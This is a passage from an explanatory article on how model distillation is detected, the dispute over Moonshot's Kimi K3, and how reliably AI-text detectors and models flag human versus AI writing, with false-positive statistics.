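Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Many companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the test may fail for the teachers whose developers complain most about distillation. Rawat and colleagues also didn't test students with several teachers, so they don't know which model the method would identify if one wrote the training data and another rewrote it.

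A developer can prepare for this problem by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), student models trained on 40,000 watermarked texts learned the pattern, and a detector found it in about 80% of their texts, compared with 1.4% for students of an unmarked teacher. If texts are independent, five or more of ten texts from a student of an unmarked teacher would test positive only about once in eight million such sets. But the developer must add the watermark before anyone copies the teacher, and Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove it.

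### The dispute over Kimi K3

AI companies mostly base their accusations of distillation on records of who used their services. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June, it accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

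Such records can show that somebody collected more text than ordinary use would easily explain, but not what the laboratory did with it. Outsiders also can't check the records, whereas anyone with the right access can repeat a test on the models.

In July, Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3. Fable 5 became public on 1 July, and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have "trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS".

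This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's outputs. It doesn't rule out a short final stage of training on them, since even a few dozen answers left a trace in Rawat and colleagues' small student model. It also doesn't refute the February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

Other critics said that the US government had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had made progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the accusation against Alibaba, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that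 distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. Alibaba had not yet replied to Chen and Zhang. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general. It objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which no test of a model's outputs can establish.

Later evidence shows K3 writes like Claude. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and had them name the laboratory behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by K3 and by another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. By comparison, for Moonshot's earlier models, Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6.

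A detector may also name a familiar laboratory because it doesn't recognise a new model. Desai and colleagues checked the detectors' explanations and concluded that this was the main reason for the attribution in most of the other open models attributed to Claude. The detectors noted specific habits of Claude's, such as dry wit, far more often in K3 and GLM-5.3 than in earlier models from the same laboratories. That makes distillation more likely, but K3 could also have picked up some of the style from web pages containing Claude's writing.

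A model's writing can also resemble that of a different model from the one its developer is accused of copying. The detectors attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT, although Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude. The attribution and the accusation could both be right, because US agencies have said that Alibaba distilled GPT-5, and a model distilled from several others may write like only one of them.

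In the same tests, Fable 5.2 identified the laboratory behind 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It could therefore tell that Claude wrote a report, but probably not that a stronger Claude model wrote a report credited to a weaker one.

### People who submit a model's work

A quality test is especially unreliable when a person submits a model's work, because students are supposed to improve and AI text isn't always better than theirs. AI-text detectors instead use an identity test, which checks whether the writing resembles that of AI models in general. They usually need only one text. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words.

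The baseline for honest writing is text that people certainly wrote themselves. The table shows results for Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors, and for Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that Desai and colleagues asked for a judgment. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Detector and source | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible rate |
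|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1, Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, recent news | 812 | about 4 | 1.1% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, 2026 citation study | 200 | 0 each | 1.5% |

The perfect score in the citation study, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), is much weaker evidence than it looks because the sample was small. Pangram alone labeled the news articles as human-written, so Gemini may have been right about some of them. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram's developer, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very few false positives when it tested both commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed.

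These low rates depend on what counts as a positive. Both commercial detectors can also label a text "mixed". In the admissions study, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident judgments also counted as AI use. If the rate went from 0.01% to 0.1%, a university with 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them instead of 10.

Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero as human. Either GPTZero missed many AI articles or Pangram mislabelled many human ones, and the comparison can't show which because nobody knows who wrote the articles.

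Detectors may wrongly flag some honest writers more often than others. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that texts with more academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores from GPTZero, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.32 in collections from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025. Chatbot use can't explain the 2013–2015 correlation, so people who write formally may be more likely to be falsely accused. But the link is modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, and a higher score may still be too low to trigger a flag. Desai and colleagues' false-positive rates cover only English texts, so they don't show how often detectors wrongly flag texts in other languages.

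It is less clear whether a text counts as AI writing when a person wrote it and a model edited it. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 correctly labelled 81% of these edited texts, compared with 96.5% of texts that were entirely AI. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. Whether a student who used a model to correct grammar is found guilty of submitting AI writing could therefore depend on the definition used.

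A person can also take a model's ideas and write them up in their own words. A detector of AI prose should classify such a text as human-written, even if the ideas are far beyond what the person could have produced. Desai and colleagues had the models judge separately who came up with the ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of these texts, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The sample seems to have included only about 50 such texts, all stories, so it is too early to rely on this method for essays or research.

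An investigator can also test whether a text resembles its supposed author's other writing. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, without a list of candidates. This might help clear a well-known writer of a false accusation. It would rarely help a student, because the models can identify only people whose writing was probably in their training data. Opus 5.5 named the right author for less than 2% of texts by people it had labelled as unfamiliar.
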